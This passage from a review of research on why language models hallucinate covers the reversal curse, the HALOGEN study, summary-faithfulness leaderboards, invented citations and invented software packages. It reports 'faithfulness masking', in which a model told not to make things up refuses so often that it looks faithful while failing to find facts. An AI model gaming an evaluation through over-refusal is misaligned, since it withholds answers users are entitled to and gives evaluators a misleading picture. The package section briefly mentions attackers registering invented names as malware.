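The rarity explanation can fit these results if each order of a fact is counted separately. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the parent seldom comes before the celebrity in GPT-4's training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because word frequencies are so uneven, with a long tail of rare words. They found that training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

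How common each name is also matters. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, counted names in the public training data of the OLMo models and asked OLMo 2 32B yes-or-no questions about true facts. For marriages between someone whose name appeared at least 100,000 times and someone whose name appeared at most 1,000 times, the model confirmed 70.9% when the question put the common name first and 45.0% when it put the rare name first. When both names were common, order made no significant difference. Because all the facts were true, the model may just have been more likely to say "yes" when a common name came first, whether or not it recognised the marriage.

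Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a failure of recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the original direction and 74% when it was reversed, and thinking narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original direction. They infer that the models had learned the connection in both directions but had trouble producing the answer when the question was reversed.

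A model can also pass the multiple-choice test by working backward from the options. If the options for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son include Tom Cruise, the model can recall Cruise's mother and match her name to the question, which requires only the direction it has already learned, from son to mother. Thinking may help in the same way, by letting a model list possible sons and check each one.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) offers evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. After ordinary next-word training, models answered almost no reversed questions correctly, even though they had seen many other facts in both orders. Training them to fill in hidden words raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B and 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older kind of model that uses the text on both sides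 of a word. When the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell to zero.

Even in the models that succeeded, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent mapping from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the improved training probably stored the reverse as a second entry rather than linking the two directions, though a more complex link remains possible.

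If models store facts in only one direction, some of the failures that Calderon and colleagues attribute to recall are failures of storage. Their encoding questions test only the original direction, so a model can pass them without having stored the reverse. The fact would appear in the training data and be counted there, but the model would not have learned the reverse.

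## Whether the explanation holds across domains

If gaps in the training data cause hallucination, models should make most of their errors in domains that the data cover thinly, few where coverage is good, and fewer still when the request itself supplies the facts. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this. It measures hallucination in nine kinds of task, then searches training corpora for the origins of the errors.

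### Nine tasks compared

The researchers wrote 10,923 requests and collected about 150,000 replies from 14 models, all released by 2024. Software split each reply into small claims and checked each one against a source suited to the task. It looked up Python packages (ready-made code that a program can import) in the official Python index, and paper titles in Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of research. For summaries, a language model judged whether the original article supported each claim.

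The table gives the results for GPT-4, one of the best models in the test, and for OLMo 7B, whose training corpus is public. Each percentage is the average share of claims in a reply that were false or unsupported. In the last three tasks the models should have declined to answer, so the table also shows how often they answered anyway.

| Task | What coverage predicts | GPT-4 | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
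| Summarise a news article | Very few errors, since the article supplies the facts | 3% | 9% |
| Simplify a passage | Very few errors, for the same reason | 5% | 14% |
| Write Python code that uses packages | Few errors with popular packages | 4% | 6% |
| Write a biography | More errors for obscure people | 13% | 62% |
| Count and list items by letter, such as planets that start with M | Few errors | 63% | 87% |
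| Answer yes or no, with evidence | Few errors on well-documented subjects | 86% | 87% |
| List more items than exist, such as two continents with a V in their names | Few errors | 65% (answered 39%) | 85% (answered 43%) |
| Find references that support a false claim | Many errors, since few such papers exist | 33% (answered 48%) | 75% (answered 95%) |
| Describe a meeting between people whose lives did not overlap | Few errors if the data give both people's dates | Answered almost none | Answered 66% |

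Some of the highest hallucination rates occur on subjects that any large corpus covers thoroughly. Many documents list the planets and the US states, yet most of GPT-4's claims in the letter task were wrong. The difficulty was probably spelling, as it was when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

The 86% rate for yes-or-no questions depends heavily on the design of the test. The questions ask whether a number is prime, whether a state ever had a senator who attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The right answer is always "yes" for the primes and always "no" for the others. A model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" can therefore affect its score more than its knowledge does, which may be why RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, had a rate of only 39%.

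The low rates should also be interpreted with caution. When the researchers checked 100 claims from summaries by hand, they disagreed with the software on 9, a larger share than the 3% it flagged for GPT-4. Alpaca 7B invented no packages, but it imported only 29 in response to 1,085 requests, while GPT-4 imported 1,348.

### Tracing errors to training text

Ravichander and colleagues sorted errors into three types according to what they found in the corpora:

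- Type A: the corpus contains the correct fact.
- Type B: the corpus contains the false statement, or a statement that misleads when taken out of context.
- Type C: the corpus contains neither.

If a chatbot says Tobias Darwin was born in Shrewsbury, the error is Type A if the corpus includes the parish newsletter that gives his birthplace as Louth, Type B if it includes the careless family-history site, and both if it includes both. Only Type C errors clearly fit the claim that the fact was missing from the corpus.

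| Errors examined | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages | 25 to 73 names per model | 38% to 72% of the names appear in the corpus (Type B) |
| Senators' education | 500 errors | The corpus commonly contains the correct college for the Llama models (Type A) |
| Impossible meetings | 100 errors for each of three models | Both names rarely appear in one document, so few errors are Type B |
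| News summaries by the better models | 100 claims | 83% misrepresent the article and 17% add something to it |
| Simplified passages by the better models | 100 claims | 49% insert information, 49% substitute it and 7% delete it, with some overlap |

The types mean different things in different rows. For the meetings, Type A requires only that the corpus give each person's dates of birth and death in a document that names the person. The corpus doesn't need to include a statement that Friedrich Nietzsche never met James Watt. A model has to infer this from Watt's death in 1819 and Nietzsche's birth in 1844.

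A Type A error is also evidence that the fact was in the training data, but not that it appeared there often. A senator's college may appear in only one Wikipedia article, and the researchers did not count how many documents mention it. The senator results therefore don't show whether such facts appeared too few times for the models to learn them, or whether the models learned them but failed to recall them.

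The choice of corpus is another weakness. The researchers could compare only OLMo's errors with the model's own training text, which contained 28 of the 73 packages OLMo invented. The developers of the Llama models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had not published their training data, so the researchers searched the web corpus C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for the GPT models. The 72% figure means that C4 contained 21 of the 29 names Llama 3 70B produced. A fact missing from C4 may still have been in Llama's training data. The researchers also searched for facts as the models worded them, so they could miss a fact that a document states differently or only implies.

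Finding a false statement in a corpus does not prove that it caused the error. Some of the invented packages have names like "my_class" and "your_module", which programmers use as placeholders in examples, so a large web corpus very likely contains them. To establish a cause, someone would have to delete the relevant documents and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions.

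### When the request supplies the text

Errors in the summaries are harder to explain by missing facts. The better models' errors were mostly misrepresentations of the text they were given, often naming the wrong person or thing or describing the wrong action. Parikh and colleagues had already found that older systems hallucinate even after training on well-matched examples.

OLMo 7B more often added claims. These additions made up 46% of a further 50 errors, and many were about dates or times. Ravichander and colleagues read ten relevant training documents for each addition they could check and found no source for any of these additions.

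Newer models still hallucinate when they summarize. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, ranks models by how often their summaries contain one. Its test has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and the model is instructed to use only the article, not its own knowledge. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports March 2026 rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

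Gemini 3 Pro led its rivals in factual recall at the time, but a small, cheap model from the same company wrote more faithful summaries. This may be because a model that recalls more facts has more background to add, and faithfulness scoring counts background that is not supported by the source text as a hallucination even when it is true.

Hallucination rates were also higher for long articles and for complex ones, such as a technical manual for a computer chip. Such manuals are probably rarer in training text than news stories, but they are also harder to summarise, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

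These rates look worse than GPT-4's 3% partly because the tests use different units. Vectara reports the share of summaries that its software judges unfaithful as a whole, while the earlier test reported the share of claims that were unsupported. GPT-4's 298 unsupported claims could have affected up to 23% of its 1,278 summaries. The software's judgments are also open to doubt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by Vectara staff, examines the software's shortcomings but also concludes that models frequently contradict or go beyond a text they have been given.

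Medical summaries also contain unsupported claims. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), two small models summarised clinical documents, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged that about 38% of their passages lacked full support in the source. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One person scored the 51 samples on six aspects of faithfulness. The models did worst at avoiding unsupported claims, but they usually reported statistics correctly.

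The length of the supplied text can affect hallucination more than the information missing from it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models documents and asked them about things that did not exist. GLM-4.5 invented nothing when the documents totaled 32,000 tokens, but most models invented more as the documents grew longer. These things were missing at every length, so their absence cannot explain the increase.

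A model can score well on such tests without reading the text well. When researchers told ChatGPT-5-mini not to make anything up, it refused to answer so often that it appeared almost perfectly faithful even in conditions where it failed to find the facts. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) calls this "faithfulness masking" and recommends reporting how many facts a model finds alongside how many it invents.

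### Graphs and tables

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the errors a model makes when the request contains all the facts it needs. They put 5,000 questions about films to Llama 2 7B. With each question they supplied about 20 facts from a database, written in the form "Conspiracy release_year 2001", and these included the answer. The model still got some answers wrong.

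To see why, they measured two things inside the model as it answered. The first was how strongly the model's attention concentrated on the facts that link the question directly to the answer. Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect each new word. The second was alignment, or how closely the model's internal state while writing the answer resembled its internal state for the supplied facts. They divided the answers at the midpoint of each measure and repeated the analysis on questions that require two steps and on questions about tables.

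| Alignment with the supplied facts | Concentration on the direct link | Wrong, one-step questions | Wrong, two-step questions | Wrong, table questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| Low | High | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model errs when its internal state drifts away from the supplied facts and back towards what it memorised in training. The lowest error rate in each column of their results does occur with high alignment, but they did not check whether the wrong answers matched anything the model had memorised. The correlation between alignment and correct answers was only 0.15 on one-step questions, and on two-step questions concentration made more difference than alignment. The study is observational, and none of its models had more than about 7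 billion parameters.

The error rates may overstate hallucination. The scoring counts an answer as a hallucination if it shares too few words with the expected one. Under the usual form of this rule, the correct answer "The movie Conspiracy was released in the year 2001" scores 0.25 against the expected answer "2001", below the pass mark of 0.3. Table questions can require counting or comparing rows, so rates above 80% may reflect a small model's difficulty with those tasks more than its tendency to invent facts.

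Despite these faults, the study shows that a gap in the training data cannot be why a model gives the wrong release year when the request contains the right one. Overshadowing could still explain the error, since a more common association may outweigh the supplied fact.

### Invented references and court cases

A request for a paper on a topic usually has many right answers, so an invented paper does not show that the model lacked any particular fact. Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no reason to expect such errors, because titles recur in many documents. Yet models have often invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports rates of 19.9% to 91.4% in experiments from 2023 to 2025, and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) gives 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how researchers asked.

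*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes one of the first studies of made-up references, in which Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Both models had presumably been trained on a great deal of academic text, so such a large difference suggests that the rate depends on the model as well as on how well the training data covers the topic.

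Rarity helps predict which references a model gets right. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* explains that a little-studied or highly specialised topic has fewer accessible papers, so the model has less to draw on. Several findings are consistent with this. Niimi found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, and Kandpal and colleagues found a similar relationship between accuracy on trivia questions and the number of relevant documents. A study of economics found that GPT-3.5 became less reliable as requests became more specialised. In *GhostCite* (2026), the real references that models repeated most often were famous papers, such as the one introducing U-Net, a method for analysing medical images. Invented references varied much more between attempts.

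Overgeneralisation explains the form of made-up references and cases better than rarity does. Walters and Wilder noticed that made-up references often combine real authors with titles that do not exist. A reference has a fixed pattern of names, title, journal and year, and a model can fill in each part plausibly without having learned of any paper that fits. Invented court cases probably arise in the same way, since case names and citations follow even stricter conventions. Coverage would then affect how often the model can produce a real case, and when it can't, it would follow the conventions to produce a convincing substitute.

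*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that looking references up in a database consistently reduces citation errors. But access to the facts does not always prevent errors. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, which tests models in multi-turn conversations, describes its tasks as hard for the leading models even with web search.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference has risen by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Most of the affected papers have only a few. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match no known work rose by 7.4 points on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science, and by 1.4 points in PubMed Central, a medical archive. Authors in different fields may use chatbots more or less often, and medical journals may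 check references more carefully, so the difference doesn't show that models know medicine better.

### Invented software packages

Programming is among the best-covered subjects on the web, so if gaps in training data explain hallucination, models should invent few software packages, and mostly in place of obscure ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models on the same 39,969 programming requests. Invented packages made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of those the models mentioned. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These errors are a security risk because an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malware.

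All five models invented the same 104 package names. So much agreement would be very unlikely if each model had guessed at random when it lacked a fact. Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, which then ends up in every model's training data. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, JavaScript code can refer to "@ember/service", but nobody can install a package of that name because the Ember framework ships the module inside its main package.

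The first cause matches the Type B errors that Ravichander and colleagues found in training corpora. They list several ways a real name can lead to an error. The name may belong to a private part of someone's project, a function inside a larger package, or an abandoned package. In each case the training data contain the name, but the model is wrong about what it refers to. Adding more documents of the same kind would not correct this.

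Rarity may still play some part. More than half of the 104 names differ by a single character from a registered package, so some could be real names recalled imperfectly. The models also made about twice as many errors on requests written by a language model as on real questions from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum. Churilov suggests that the artificial requests may resemble the training data less.

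Measured rates depend heavily on what counts as a package. Earlier versions of the study listed more shared names, but 26 of those names came from correct code. A programmer installs "djangorestframework" but imports it as "rest_framework", so a check against installable names wrongly rejects the import. *HALOGEN* also includes "rest_framework" among its examples of invented packages, so some of the imports that its researchers counted as errors and traced to training data were correct.

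The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking of models. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned but the lowest share of replies containing one (2.2%), because it declined or failed to produce usable code for almost a third of the requests.

Comparisons between programming languages can also mislead. All five models invented more packages in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of the 2024 result. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, had rates of 5.1% in Python and 1.7% in JavaScript. Models may know JavaScript better, but JavaScript's registry also has about 4.2 million names, nearly five times as many as Python's, so a made-up name is more likely to exist by chance.

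### Less common languages, specialist medicine and recent events

The long-tail account should explain hallucination best where training text is scarce. Arabic has much less text online than English, and in *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions, three models gave false answers more than 80% of the time. Factual errors were far more common than failures to follow a supplied text or an instruction, as we would expect if the models lacked knowledge.

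However, the test uses questions likely to provoke hallucination and has no matching set in English. The three worst models included Jais, which was built for Arabic, and OpenAI's o3. A shortage of Arabic training text is unlikely to fully explain both models' poor results.

Within Arabic, error rates for different subjects don't clearly follow how well the training data covers them. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 4,000 answers from Fanar-1-9B, another model built for Arabic. The share with at least one error was 49.7% for Islamic knowledge, 47.5% for geography, 46.4% for science and 35.3% for history. Islamic knowledge had the highest share, although Arabic text probably covers Islam especially well. Answers about religion often include quotations and sources that experts can check, which may raise their error rate. Different experts also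 wrote the questions for each subject, with no common scale of difficulty.

The multilingual study of OLMo's pretraining gives better evidence that models learn fewer facts when text is scarce. Across languages, how often a fact appeared in the training data predicted whether the model recalled it. However, the study measured accuracy rather than false answers.

Specialist medicine also fits the explanation, though few studies measure training-data coverage directly. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined neurocritical care, the treatment of patients with life-threatening brain conditions. A GPT model fabricated 27% of its references and Grok fabricated 50%, including clinical trials that never took place. Both models' training data presumably contained little about the specialty, so thin coverage alone cannot explain why Grok's rate was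 nearly twice as high. The study also didn't include a common branch of medicine for comparison, so the rates don't show how much of the problem is due to the specialty.

Training data is certain to lack events that happened after the data ends. In the multiple-choice test of OLMo 2, the models scored only somewhat better than chance on such events, and clearly worse than on entities that their corpus named just once.

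Among the references that models generated in *GhostCite*, 27.6% of those dated 2000 were invented, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Newer papers have had less time to attract citations, and the newest may be missing from the training data altogether, so both rarity and absence predict a higher rate for recent years. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the model also makes up the date of an invented paper. If models tend to give invented papers recent dates, the rate for recent years will be high even if they recall real recent papers fairly well.

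Facts can also become outdated. Churilov found that models still suggest at least 23 package names that once hosted malware and that the registries have since removed or blocked. A model that learned such a name from older text may be recalling a fact that used to be true, and more copies of that text would only reinforce the error. Correcting it would require training data that includes the removal.
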